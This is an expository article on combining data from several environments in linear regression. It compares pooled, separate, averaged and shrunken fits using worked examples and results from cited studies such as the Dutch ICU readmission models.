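# Learning one regression from several environments: pooling, worst-case robustness and invariance

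## Environments, fits and what counts as a good prediction

Regression from several environments is the problem of predicting an outcome from a set of inputs when the data come from more than one source (several hospitals, countries, periods or experiments) and the relation between inputs and outcome differs somewhat between them. Statisticians call it multi-study prediction, and machine-learning researchers call it domain generalisation. A typical case is a model that three Dutch intensive care units use to estimate the chance that a patient who leaves the unit will be readmitted or die within seven days. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model on data from two teaching hospitals, OLVG in Amsterdam and Maasstad in Rotterdam, and tested them on a third, Amsterdam University Medical Center. They measured performance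 by the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who was readmitted or died above a random patient who was not readmitted and survived, so guessing scores 50%.

At the university hospital, the Maasstad model reached 69.7% and the OLVG model 70.5%. A model trained on both hospitals' patients reached 71.1%, and one trained on the university hospital's own patients reached 76.5%. At Maasstad and OLVG, the joint model matched the local ones almost exactly (70.9% and 74.0%). Combining the data therefore did no harm at the hospitals that supplied it. At the university hospital, it improved on the OLVG model by perhaps half a point, which is about the size of the variation between test splits.

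Most of the shortfall seems to come from heart-surgery patients. At the university hospital, 2.2% of these patients returned or died, but the joint model predicted 6.8% on average. For everyone else it was nearly right (9.3% predicted, 9.2% observed). It also ranked patients within each group almost as well as the hospital's own model did, so it mainly underestimated the difference in risk between the groups. Dam and colleagues suspect that differences in surgical technique and local discharge protocols are responsible. If they are right, more patients from OLVG and Maasstad would not have helped much.

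### Notation and three fits

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution of inputs and outcome. Suppose there are K of them, with n observations from each, and that every observation consists of d inputs x₁, …, x_d and an outcome y. Linear regression predicts y by a weighted sum b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d. The true relation in environment e is

y = β₁^e x₁ + … + β_d^e x_d + noise,

where the noise averages zero whatever the inputs are and has variance σ_e². The superscript marks the environment, and β^e stands for the whole list of true coefficients there. (An intercept is just an input that always equals 1.) The Dutch score uses boosted decision trees, not a weighted sum, but the distinctions below carry over, and in the linear case one can do the sums by hand.

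The squared error of a prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome. Least squares chooses the coefficients b with the smallest total squared error over a set of data, and the three basic fits differ in which data they use.

- The **separate fit** b̂^e uses environment e alone. It needs more observations than inputs, or else some penalty on large coefficients.
- The **pooled fit** uses all Kn observations as if they came from one place. Machine-learning papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.
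- The **averaged fit** is w₁b̂¹ + … + w_K b̂^K, a weighted average of the separate fits with weights that sum to 1.

Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, call the pooled fit merging and the averaged fit ensembling. They point out that for linear models, averaging the K predictions gives the same result as averaging the K coefficient lists and then predicting.

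Pooling and averaging are closer relatives than they look. Write X_e for the table of inputs in environment e, one row per observation. The pooled fit is then

(Σ_e X_eᵀX_e)⁻¹ Σ_e X_eᵀX_e b̂^e,

which is again a weighted average of the separate fits, except that the data set the weights. With a single input of mean zero, an environment where that input has variance 4 counts four times as much as an environment where it has variance 1. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and the samples are large, the pooled fit and the equally weighted average come out the same. They part company when some environments carry much more information about a coefficient than others do, or when samples are small.

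### What can differ between environments

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the outcome's dependence on them stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise cats and dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. Under conditional shift, the dependence changes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of food stamps in the United States, where each state has its own eligibility rules, so two households with identical attributes can have different chances of receiving them in different states. A change in noise level affects only the scatter around the best prediction, not the prediction. For example, patients at two hospitals may follow the same average course but fluctuate more from day to day at one of them.

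Strictly, a change in noise level is also a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. It deserves its own name because the coefficients don't need to change, though it can seriously distort the results of a method that compares raw errors between environments. Terminology is inconsistent across papers. Many use "concept shift" for conditional shift, and *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" for a change in the inputs given the outcome, rather than in the outcome given the inputs.

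Covariate shift is harmless to a linear regression only if the true relation is linear. Suppose that y = x² in every environment. The best straight line has slope 2 if the inputs are symmetric around 1, and slope 6 if they are symmetric around 3. Someone comparing the two slopes would report a conditional shift, even though the relation is the same in both environments.

The kind of shift one sees also depends on which inputs the data include. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained a classifier on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%, and they attributed 89% of the drop to conditional shift. When they added a census variable for how well the person speaks English, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. The relation between income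 and the original inputs differed between the two places largely because English proficiency, which was not among those inputs, also differed.

To split a drop like that, one has to compare like with like. The method that Liu and colleagues used comes from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), whose example is a model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error for people with inputs x in the training state, and R_Q(x) the same in the other state. The method constructs a shared distribution of inputs that covers only the kinds of people found in both states, then walks from one state to the other in three steps:

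1. Keep R_P and move from the training state's inputs to the shared ones. The change in average error belongs to covariate shift.
2. Hold the inputs at the shared distribution and replace R_P by R_Q. This change belongs to conditional shift.
3. Keep R_Q and move from the shared inputs to the new state's inputs. This is covariate shift again.

The three changes add up to the whole drop. Step 2 compares errors, so its change also includes any rise in the noise level.

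Liu and colleagues applied the split to 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of the pairs, conditional shift accounted for over half of the fall. To get a clean covariate shift, they had to create one by training mostly on young Californians and testing mostly on older ones. Their data were census and traffic tables, where important inputs are often missing. They expect strong conditional shift to be rarer for images, because a picture usually contains most of the information needed to name the object. Regression on tabular data therefore has to treat conditional shift as the normal case, and methods disagree mostly about how to handle it.

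### Two different goals

People combine environments for one of two goals, and it is not always clear from the literature which. One goal is to predict better in an environment that has already supplied labelled data, meaning inputs together with their outcomes. Data from other environments then supplement the local data, and the baseline is a separate fit to the local data alone. With enough local observations, this baseline becomes very hard to beat, because it converges to the best coefficients for that environment and the other environments can add nothing.

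The other goal is to predict in a new environment that has supplied no labelled data, which rules out fitting a separate regression there. A larger n does not remove the difficulty, because even exact knowledge of the coefficients in all K observed environments does not determine the coefficients in a new one. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of using data from ten countries to predict in all the others, and using economic data up to today to predict under future conditions. The set of environments that matter is typically much larger than the set observed, and predicting in the unobserved ones requires an assumption about how they relate to the observed ones.

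Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, measured how the usefulness of outside data changes as local data accumulate. They used nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with about 400,000 patients, and treated one database at a time as the target. With very few local patients, a model trained only on the other databases did best. With more, it was best to start from that outside model and refit it to the local patients. With enough local patients, a model trained on them alone did best. For five of the six databases of mainly adult patients on which they trained, the outside data were worth roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For a children's hospital in China, the outside data were worth about 100 local patients when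 the task was to predict blood lactate or creatinine. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compares a European university hospital with a Boston database, similarly concludes that outside data help only when local data are scarce or missing.

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, in effect changed goals between two versions of its sepsis alarm. The first was a single model distributed to hundreds of hospitals. The second allows retuning on each site's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined four health systems, all of which had retuned the model before switching it on. The AUROC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. Retuning cannot explain all of the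 improvement, since Epic also replaced a logistic regression with boosted trees. Still, comparing the two versions partly means comparing answers to different questions, and a good score for the second is weak evidence of how well it would do, untuned, at a fifth site.

### Average error, worst-case error and regret

Let R_e(b) be the expected squared error of coefficients b in environment e. The average error is the mean of R_e(b) over the environments, and the pooled fit minimises it when sample sizes are equal. The worst-case error is the largest R_e(b) over a set of environments, which may be the K training environments or a larger uncertainty set that includes unsampled ones. The set must be limited, because if the coefficients in a new environment could take any value, every predictor would have unbounded worst-case error and the criterion could not distinguish between them.

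Both quantities mix up two sources of error. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 at the University of Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and those figures alone do not reveal whether the Michigan model is worse or the Michigan patients are harder to predict. Regret separates the two. It is a predictor's error in an environment minus the error of the best predictor for that environment. As Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, show, if the class of allowed predictors contains the true regression, the noise variance cancels:

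regret = R_e(b) − σ_e² = the mean squared gap between the predictions of b and those of β^e.

For the Dutch score, the 5.4-point AUROC gap between the joint model and the university hospital's own model is roughly analogous to regret.

Minimising the worst-case error and minimising the worst-case regret can lead to different predictors. Take one input with variance 1 and two environments, a quiet one with slope 0 and noise variance 1, and a noisy one with slope 1 and noise variance 9. A predictor with slope b has error 1 + b² in the quiet environment and 9 + (1 − b)² in the noisy one. The noisy environment has the larger error for any b between 0 and 1, so minimising the worst-case error gives b = 1. This slope has a regret of 1 in the quiet environment, in exchange for a lower error in the noisy one, where most of the error is unavoidable. The slope ½ has a regret of only ¼ in each. *Minimax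 Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) contains a similar pair of distributions, in which the predictor with the smallest worst-case error has a worst-case regret of 0.21 and an alternative has 0.03.

Unequal noise is common in practice. Londschien and colleagues found that differences in error between their intensive-care databases were far larger than the improvement from any method, and that the databases with the largest errors were not necessarily those that had shifted most. The drawback of regret is that estimating the best achievable error in an environment requires labelled data from it. For a new environment, one can reason about regret beforehand but measure it only once labelled data are available.

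### Three environments and two inputs

A small example lets us compare methods by arithmetic. It has two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and three environments of equal size with the same noise variance. The true coefficients in the three environments are (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 0.5). The first input has the same effect in every environment, but the second input's effect is four times as large in the first two as in the third. We assume the samples are large enough that estimation error is negligible.

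Because the inputs are independent with variance 1, the regret of a predictor (b₁, b₂) is the sum of the squared gaps between its coefficients and the true ones. Its average over the three environments is

(b₁ − 1)² + [2(b₂ − 2)² + (b₂ − 0.5)²] / 3.

The first term vanishes at b₁ = 1. The second is smallest at the mean of the three second coefficients, (2 + 2 + 0.5)/3 = 1.5. The pooled fit is therefore (1, 1.5), which is not the correct answer in any of the environments. In an environment with coefficients (1, t), this fit adds (1.5 − t)² to the unavoidable noise, which is 0.25 in each of the first two environments and 1 in the third.

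For somebody who only needs predictions in these three environments, that added error brings no benefit, since with this much data the separate fits add none. In a fourth environment, how well a fit predicts depends on t. The pooled fit adds no error there if t is 1.5, but adds 6.25 if t is −1. The calculation doesn't determine t. Partial pooling, worst-case methods, invariance-based methods and other methods each rely on a different assumption about it, so they give different second coefficients from the same three environments.

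## Separate fits or one pooled fit

The simplest policy is to fit each environment from its own data alone. This requires no assumption about how the environments resemble each other, and data from elsewhere can't bias the fit. If the linear relation holds in environment e, the separate fit b̂^e is right on average, and its only error comes from the noise in n observations. The Dutch university hospital's own model clearly beat the joint one, and results like this make people wary of other hospitals' data.

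Separate fits have the drawback that each uses a smaller sample. With 50 observations and 10 inputs, noise alone can change the coefficients substantially, and pooling data from four similar environments would average out much of that noise. Whether separate fits are still better depends on how similar the environments are, and a simple model of their differences gives a clear answer.

### When combining wins

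Write the true coefficients in environment e as

β^e = β + δ^e,

where β is a centre that all environments share and δ^e is the environment's own deviation from it. Suppose the deviations are independent of each other, average zero, and have variance τ² for every coefficient. This τ² is the heterogeneity, and statisticians call the set-up a random-effects model. Suppose also that the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, that the noise variance is σ² everywhere, and that every environment has the same design, meaning the same table of inputs. The pooled fit and the equally weighted averaged fit are then identical, so "the combined fit" can stand for either.

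Regret is again the sum of the squared coefficient gaps. For the separate fit, each gap comes only from noise and has variance σ²/n, so the expected regret is dσ²/n.

The combined fit estimates β plus the mean of the K deviations, with noise of variance only σ²/(Kn). In a sampled environment, δ^e is itself one of the K deviations in that mean, so the difference between the two has variance τ²(1 − 1/K), slightly less than τ². The expected regret is

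d[τ²(1 − 1/K) + σ²/(Kn)].

Compared with fitting each environment separately, pooling reduces the variance of each coefficient by (1 − 1/K)σ²/n and adds (1 − 1/K)τ² of squared bias. Pooling therefore has the lower mean squared error exactly when τ² < σ²/n, and separate fits are better once n exceeds σ²/τ². Because both terms share the factor 1 − 1/K, the number of environments K changes the size of the difference but not which method is better.

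In a new environment, the closest substitute for a separate fit is the fit from one sampled environment, chosen without knowing which is most similar. The two environments' true coefficients deviate independently from the mean, so the expected regret is d[2τ² + σ²/n]. The pooled fit's expected regret is d[τ²(1 + 1/K) + σ²/(Kn)]. Both terms are smaller for any K above 1, so the pooled fit has lower expected regret however large τ² is.

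Here are the numbers for σ² = 1, n = 50, d = 10 and K = 5, where the break-even heterogeneity is 1/50 = 0.02.

| Expected regret | τ² = 0.01 | τ² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled environment, separate fit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sampled environment, combined fit | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| New environment, one borrowed fit | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| New environment, combined fit | 0.16 | 0.64 |

With τ² = 0.05, the combined fit is a poor choice for the five environments that supplied the data but the better choice for a sixth. The choice of fit therefore depends on whether it will be used in those environments or in a new one.

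For the sixth environment, unlimited data from the same five environments would lower the regret only from 0.64 to 0.60, while five more environments with 50 observations each would lower it to 0.57. No amount of either would bring it below dτ² = 0.50, because the sixth environment has its own deviation, which nobody has observed.

The formula dσ²/n understates the error of the separate fit when there are many inputs. If the inputs are random draws from a normal distribution, the exact error is dσ²/(n − d − 1), which is 0.26 in the example instead of 0.20. With 40 inputs and the same 50 observations, it is 4.4 instead of 0.8, and the break-even heterogeneity against an averaged fit rises from 0.02 to 0.11. Separate least squares therefore becomes a poor choice well before the inputs outnumber the observations.

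### Judging from data whether to combine

In practice, τ² is unknown. With only two datasets, one can drop the random-effects model and work directly with the distance between the two coefficient lists. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, proved that merging two datasets lowers the total prediction error exactly when a multiple of the noise variance exceeds a weighted squared distance between the lists. With the simple inputs used above, the squared distance must be less than 2dσ²/n. Under the random-effects model the squared distance averages 2dτ², and substituting this average gives the same rule as before, τ² < σ²/n.

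Fitting the data both ways and keeping whichever has the smaller error on the sample works badly, because separate fits have more freedom to follow the noise and so look better than they are. Kim and colleagues simulated pairs of datasets with known coefficients and counted how often this method and an algorithm built on their inequality chose correctly. When the two coefficient lists were identical, merging was right, and comparing sample losses led to that choice only 17.3% of the time, against 82.7% for the algorithm. With a typical gap of 0.1 per coefficient, merging was still right, and the figures were 20.5% and 79.4%. At a gap of 0.3, separate fits were right and comparing sample losses did slightly better, 80.5% against 73.1%, but a method biased towards separate fits will look good whenever separate fits are correct.

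Testing whether the coefficients are equal can also lead to too little pooling. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025), a paper on panel data (many individuals, each observed repeatedly), argues that such tests are often oversensitive when there are many individuals, and so discourage pooling that would have helped. The derivation above explains why. The null hypothesis is that τ² is zero, and with enough environments the test will reject it even if τ² is tiny. But whether pooling improves prediction depends on whether τ² is below σ²/n, and that threshold does not change as environments are added.

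### Pool the data or average the fits

Once the designs differ, one has to choose between the pooled fit and the averaged fit. Take one input and two environments, with 50 observations each and noise variance 1. The input has variance 4 in environment A and 1 in environment B. The pooled fit therefore gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, while the averaged fit gives each 0.5. Their expected squared errors as estimates of the shared slope β are

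- pooled: (0.8² + 0.2²)τ² + 1/250 = 0.68τ² + 0.004
- averaged: (0.5² + 0.5²)τ² + 0.5²(1/200 + 1/50) = 0.50τ² + 0.00625

The pooled fit handles noise better because it relies more on the more informative data. It handles heterogeneity worse because most of that data comes from A, whose deviation is only one draw. Pooling has the smaller error when τ² is below 0.0125, the value at which the two errors are equal, and averaging has the smaller error above it.

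Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Prediction*, a revised version of the paper that supplied the terms merging and ensembling, proved that such a transition point exists quite generally. Let S_e be the sum of the squared inputs in environment e, and S the total over all environments. For one input and least squares, their transition point is

t* = σ² × [Σ w_e²/S_e − 1/S] / [Σ S_e²/S² − Σ w_e²],

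and the averaged fit predicts at least as well as the pooled fit exactly when τ² ≥ t*. The numerator is the extra noise that averaging lets in, and the denominator is the extra heterogeneity that pooling lets in. For several inputs, matrices replace the sums. If some coefficients vary more than others, the point widens into an interval, and the theorem leaves open which fit wins inside it.

When the designs are identical and the weights are equal, both brackets are zero and the two fits are the same, so there is no transition point. If the weights are equal but the designs differ at all, a transition point always exists for least squares, provided that the linear model is correct.

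Guan and colleagues also worked out a limiting case that shows how large the stakes are. Let the number of environments grow, with n observations in each and one normally distributed input of variance v. The transition point tends to

σ² / ((n − 2)v).

With n = 50, v = 1 and σ² = 1, this threshold is 1/48, or about 0.021. Separate fits start to beat the combined fit in a sampled environment at almost the same value, 0.02, because both thresholds mark the level at which the deviations between environments become as large as the noise within one. Designs that differ only by chance are very similar, so in this limit the errors of the pooled and averaged fits as estimates of β are never more than about 4% apart. A new environment's own deviation adds τ² to both errors, which makes the relative difference even smaller. The choice between pooling and averaging matters more when the designs differ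 by more than chance, or when there are many inputs.

The separate fits can also be averaged with unequal weights. For least squares, Guan and colleagues showed that the best weight for each fit is proportional to the inverse of its expected squared prediction error. With one input, the weights are proportional to 1/(τ² + σ²/S_e). If τ² is zero, these are the pooled fit's weights, and as τ² grows, they approach equality. Pooling and plain averaging are therefore the two extremes, and someone with decent estimates of τ² and σ² can choose the right weights between them. With more inputs, the pooled fit is no longer exactly one of these weighted averages, because an average gives an environment the same weight for every coefficient and the pooled fit does not.

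### Simulations and two tests on gut bacteria

Guan and colleagues checked the theory on simulated outcomes with real inputs, measurements of gut bacteria. They used five training datasets, each with 50 observations of ten inputs, and let the effects of five inputs vary between datasets. For both least squares and ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, the better method switched from pooling to averaging at the level of heterogeneity given by the formula. The pooled fits were clearly better when there was no heterogeneity, but the averaged fits were only slightly better beyond the transition point. They also note in an earlier version of the paper that all the methods predict poorly when heterogeneity is high.

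Random forests, which are already averages of many decision trees, behaved differently. Averaging one forest per dataset either beat a single pooled forest at every level of heterogeneity or began to beat it at a much lower level than the linear theory would suggest.

The theorem treats the ridge penalty as fixed in advance, but analysts usually choose it by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data. With penalties chosen that way, the formula correctly identified the better fit every time at zero heterogeneity and 93% of the time at 0.1. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it was right in 49% to 56% of cases, about as good as guessing, but the two fits presumably perform about equally well in that range, so choosing the wrong one matters little. At 0.8 it was right in 68% of cases, which I would not call dependable.

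The same paper contains two tests on real outcomes. The task was to predict women's cholesterol from their age and the abundance of selected bacterial genes. For the first test, Guan and colleagues split one Chinese study of 151 women at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They estimated the heterogeneity at 0.005², far below the lower transition bounds of 0.266² for least squares and 0.050² for ridge. Pooling was therefore expected to predict better, and it did for all five methods they tried.

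For the second test, they trained on the Chinese study and a European one with 145 women, then predicted in a third study with 32 samples. The estimated heterogeneity was 18.322², above the upper bounds of 15.247² and 4.423², so averaging the separate fits should have predicted better than pooling. It did for least squares, ridge and a small neural network. Pooling predicted better for the lasso, a regression that drops weak inputs, and the two approaches performed about equally for random forests.

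The results of these tests agree with the theory, but the tests are not very demanding. The first used random parts of one study, which are homogeneous by construction, so its result was easy to predict. In the second, the heterogeneity estimate is based on only two environments, and Guan and colleagues warn that such estimates may be imprecise with ten or fewer. The 32 test samples came from only 13 women.

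### The extension to boosting

Boosting builds a predictor in small steps, each time fitting a simple model to the errors that remain. *Multi-Study Boosting* (Shyr, Sur and colleagues, 2022) derives a transition point for boosting with linear models, and Guan and colleagues' formula is the special case of a single full-sized step. In simulations with four training and four test datasets of 100 observations each, the method with the lower error again changed at the predicted heterogeneity. As heterogeneity grew without limit, the logarithm of the error ratio approached −0.81, which puts the averaged fit's error at about 45% of the pooled fit's. That limit includes only errors in the shared part of the relation. A new environment's own deviation adds the same amount to both errors, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

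Shyr and colleagues' test on real data is harder to interpret. They predicted the size of breast tumours from 40 gene markers, training on five studies with 643 patients and testing on four others. Pooling predicted better with ridge regression as the simple model, and averaging predicted better with regression trees. They say the ridge result supports the theory because their heterogeneity estimate was below the transition interval. But the printed estimate, 0.0432, is above the printed interval of 0.020 to 0.026, where the theory predicts that averaging should do better. Unless one of those figures is a misprint, the ridge result counts against the theory. The estimate is also somewhat arbitrary, because they chose at random which eight markers had varying effects.

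### When only the inputs differ

If the coefficients are the same everywhere, τ² is zero and pooling is better in theory. Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, studied environments that share coefficients but whose inputs have different means. They treated the coefficients as random draws and let the number of inputs grow in proportion to the number of observations. With the best penalty for each fit, pooled ridge regression still beat the best-weighted average of two separate ridge fits.

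For plain least squares with two equal environments, they give the size of the advantage. Let γ be the number of inputs divided by the total number of observations. As long as γ is below ½, the averaged fit's regret is

(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ)

times the pooled fit's. With 1,000 observations in total, the ratio is 1.125 for 100 inputs and 3 for 400. Each separate fit has only 500 observations for its 400 coefficients, and averaging two very unstable fits leaves a fairly unstable one.

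Without a penalty, however, the average of the separate fits has lower error than the pooled fit when the number of inputs is close to the total number of observations. The pooled fit becomes extremely unstable there because it can only just pass through every data point. Each separate fit already has more coefficients than observations, and the usual convention of taking the smallest coefficients that fit the data perfectly keeps it stable. A tuned penalty removes the problem. In simulations with 250 to 6,000 inputs and 2,000 observations, the averaged ridge fit had between 1.06 and 1.62 times the error of the pooled one.

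Ramchandran and Mukherjee then split the data at random, ignoring which environment each observation came from, and got the same results. The extra error therefore came entirely from dividing the sample, not from the difference in inputs. This holds for a correct linear model with equal noise, but not for a straight line fitted to a curved relation such as the earlier y = x².

### How pooling can reverse a slope

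Besides giving too much weight to some environments, pooling can produce a slope that is wrong in all of them. Suppose that two hospitals record the dose of a treatment, x, and a health score, y. In both, the dose has variance 1, and a patient who gets one more unit scores one point higher on average, so the slope is +1. The first hospital has healthy patients and gives low doses, with a mean dose of 0 and a mean score of 4. The second has sicker patients and gives high doses, with a mean dose of 4 and a mean score of 0.

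Now put the patients together in equal numbers. Within the hospitals, dose and score have a covariance of 1. Between the hospitals, the mean doses lie 2 below and 2 above the overall mean, while the mean scores lie 2 above and 2 below it, which contributes −4. The variance of the dose is 1 within hospitals plus 4 between them. The pooled slope is therefore

(1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6.

The averaged fit has slope +1. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. Guan and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Bravata and Olkin, which showed that merging heterogeneous studies can produce such spurious effects and that combining the studies' separate estimates protects against them.

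The pooled fit predicts better here than the averaged fit. The hospitals' own lines are y = 4 + x and y = −4 + x, so their average is y = x, which is off by 4 points for every patient and has a regret of 16 in each hospital. The pooled line, y = 3.2 − 0.6x, has a regret of 3.2 in each. It predicts the scores better because a high dose indicates a sicker patient in these data, but it would be a very poor guide to choosing a dose.

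The better line for a third hospital depends on that hospital's patients. If the mean dose and mean score are both 2 and the slope is still +1, the averaged line is exactly right and the pooled line has a regret of 2.56. If the sicker-patients pattern continues, with a mean dose of 8 and a mean score of −4, the averaged line has a regret of 144 and the pooled line has a regret of about 8.3.

Pooling the data but giving each hospital its own intercept works better than averaging. It recovers the slope of +1 and leaves no regret at either hospital. Predictions at the third hospital still need an intercept, and data from two hospitals provide little evidence about what it should be.

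### What the derivation assumes

The slope can reverse because the hospitals' intercepts are related to their doses. The random-effects model assumes that an environment's deviation is independent of its inputs, which keeps the pooled fit centred on β. When this assumption fails, more data of the same kind only makes the pooled estimate cluster more tightly around the wrong slope. *Beyond Pooling* reports a similar problem in models that learn their own representation of the data, where naive pooling can amplify asymmetries between environments and bias the result. It proposes training on matched samples from the environments instead of all the data.

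The deviations must also average zero around a centre that the new environment shares. Suppose every hospital willing to supply data is a large teaching hospital, and the new one is a small rural clinic. If each of the ten coefficients is 0.2 higher at the clinic, for reasons common to all such clinics, the combined fit's regret increases by 10 × 0.2² = 0.40. In the example with τ² = 0.01, the total rises from 0.16 to 0.56, and recruiting more teaching hospitals does not reduce the added 0.40. A related problem arises when environments resemble each other for a common reason, because K such environments carry less information than K independent ones.

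In every new environment, the pooled fit beats a fit borrowed from one sampled environment, but only on average and only if that environment is chosen without knowing which one resembles the new one. Someone who knows which one does may do better with that environment's fit alone. In the three-environment example of the previous section, a new environment with coefficients (1, 0.5) matches the third exactly. The third's own fit would have no regret there, whereas the pooled fit (1, 1.5) would have a regret of 1. If the environments fall into recognisable groups, it makes sense to pool within each group. Kim and colleagues formulate the general problem this way, as a search for the best partition of the datasets.

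Finally, the derivation assumes that every coefficient varies equally across environments, which is rarely plausible. In the three-environment example, the first coefficient does not vary, while the second has an estimated variance of 0.75. If each environment has 50 observations and the noise variance is 1, the threshold is 0.02, so the rule favours pooling the first coefficient and estimating the second separately. This gives an expected regret of 0.027, compared with 0.04 for separate fits and an average of about 0.51 for the fully pooled fit.

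## Shrinking each environment's fit toward a common one

If a rule picks either the separate fit or the pooled fit, a slight change in the estimate of τ² near the break-even heterogeneity can switch the answer to a quite different set of coefficients, even though the two fits have the same expected error at break-even. Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, avoids this jump by moving each separate fit part of the way toward the common estimate. The separate and pooled fits are the two ends of the range, and the analyst decides how far to move between them.

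### The best weight when the heterogeneity is known

Keep the random-effects model of the previous section, with the same design in every environment, and write b̄ for the combined fit. The shrunken fit in environment e is

b̄ + c(b̂^e − b̄),

where c is the fraction of its distance from the common estimate that the separate fit keeps. Part of that distance is a real difference between environments and part is noise. For each coefficient, the expected squared error is

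σ²/(Kn) + (1 − 1/K)[(1 − c)²τ² + c²σ²/n].

The first term is the noise in the common estimate, which no choice of c removes. Inside the brackets, the first part is the real difference that shrinkage discards and the second is the noise that it keeps. Their sum is smallest at

c = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n),

which is the share of the variation between separate fits that is real. For the earlier example, with σ² = 1, n = 50, d = 10 and K = 5, the expected regrets in a sampled environment are as follows.

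| Expected regret | τ² = 0.01 | τ² = 0.02 | τ² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Combined fit | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Shrunken fit, best c | 0.093 | 0.12 | 0.154 |

The shrunken fit beats both alternatives in every case, and by the most at τ² = 0.02, where the two alternatives perform about equally well. The weight doesn't have to be exact, because the formula implies that a shrunken fit beats the separate one as long as it removes less than twice the best fraction of the distance. At τ² = 0.05 the best fraction to remove is 2/7, so removing any fraction below 4/7 still improves on the separate fit.

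The weights depend on sample size. With τ² = 0.02 and σ² = 1, a hospital's fit should keep 29% of its distance from the centre if the hospital has 20 patients and 91% if it has 500. Weights can also differ between coefficients, which matters in the three-environment example, where only the second coefficient varies. With 50 observations per environment and noise variance 1, the formula pools the first coefficient completely and keeps 97% of the distance for the second, giving an expected regret of 0.026. With a single weight for both coefficients, the expected regret would be 0.039, barely below the 0.04 of separate fits.

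### Stein's result

All this assumes that the environments scatter around a shared centre, and it would be natural to think that the benefit depends on it. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula showing that it does not. Take p unknown quantities and measure each once, with independent normal noise of known variance σ². They can be as unrelated as a regression slope, the weight of a ship and a town's rainfall, provided that the units make the noise equal. The obvious estimate is the list of measurements X, with total expected squared error pσ². The James–Stein estimate is

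(1 − (p − 2)σ²/‖X‖²) X,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. Its total expected error is

pσ² − (p − 2)²σ⁴ E[1/‖X‖²],

which is below pσ² for every possible set of true values once p is at least 3. If ten quantities are all truly zero, the total falls from 10σ² to 2σ². If they are far from zero, ‖X‖² is large and the formula changes almost nothing, so the gain fades but never becomes a loss.

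Shrinking the whole list X slightly helps because noise tends to inflate its squared length. On average, ‖X‖² exceeds the sum of the squared true values by pσ². With one or two quantities, the data provide too little information about how far to shrink to guarantee an improvement.

The guarantee covers only the total error. Suppose that σ² = 1, nine of the ten true values are 0 and the tenth is 5. The total error falls from 10 to about 8.0, but the error for the tenth quantity rises from 1 to about 2.7, so someone who cares only about that quantity would do better without the formula.

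Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, study this situation for a company that wants to estimate the effect of one new product change and has an archive of past experiments on related changes. Stein's guarantee doesn't apply to a single target, but borrowing from past experiments can still help. If the new estimate has variance V_A and a past one has variance V_B and a known bias ε, the best weighted average lowers the expected squared error by V_A²/(ε² + V_A + V_B). With both variances at 0.02 and a bias of 0.2, the error falls from 0.02 to 0.015. But the company does not know the bias, and Zhang and colleagues warn that weighted averages based on an estimated bias can do poorly when the true bias is large.

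### Empirical Bayes, mixed-effects models and few environments

The best c depends on τ², which the data have to supply. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between the separate fits and the common estimate, over all environments and coefficients. It contains d(K − 1) independent pieces of information, and its expected value is d(K − 1)(τ² + σ²/n). This suggests estimating the fraction of the distance to remove by

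[d(K − 1) − 2](σ²/n)/S,

which is the James–Stein formula with the common estimate in place of zero. If noise and deviations are both normal, this estimate is right on average.

Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. If the environments' deviations are normal draws with variance τ², then by Bayes' rule the shrunken fit is the expected value of β^e given the data. The approach is "empirical" because the centre and τ² come from the same data instead of from prior belief. Mixed-effects models, the standard tool for grouped data in medicine and the social sciences, have the same structure, with "fixed" coefficients for the centre and "random" ones for the deviations. Their variances are usually estimated by a form of maximum likelihood, and each group's predictions come from a shrunken fit. Davis and Hector (2026), in *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear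 panel models*, give the general weight on the centre as Σ_e(Λ + Σ_e)⁻¹, where the matrix Σ_e describes the noise in environment e's coefficients and Λ describes how the true coefficients vary between environments.

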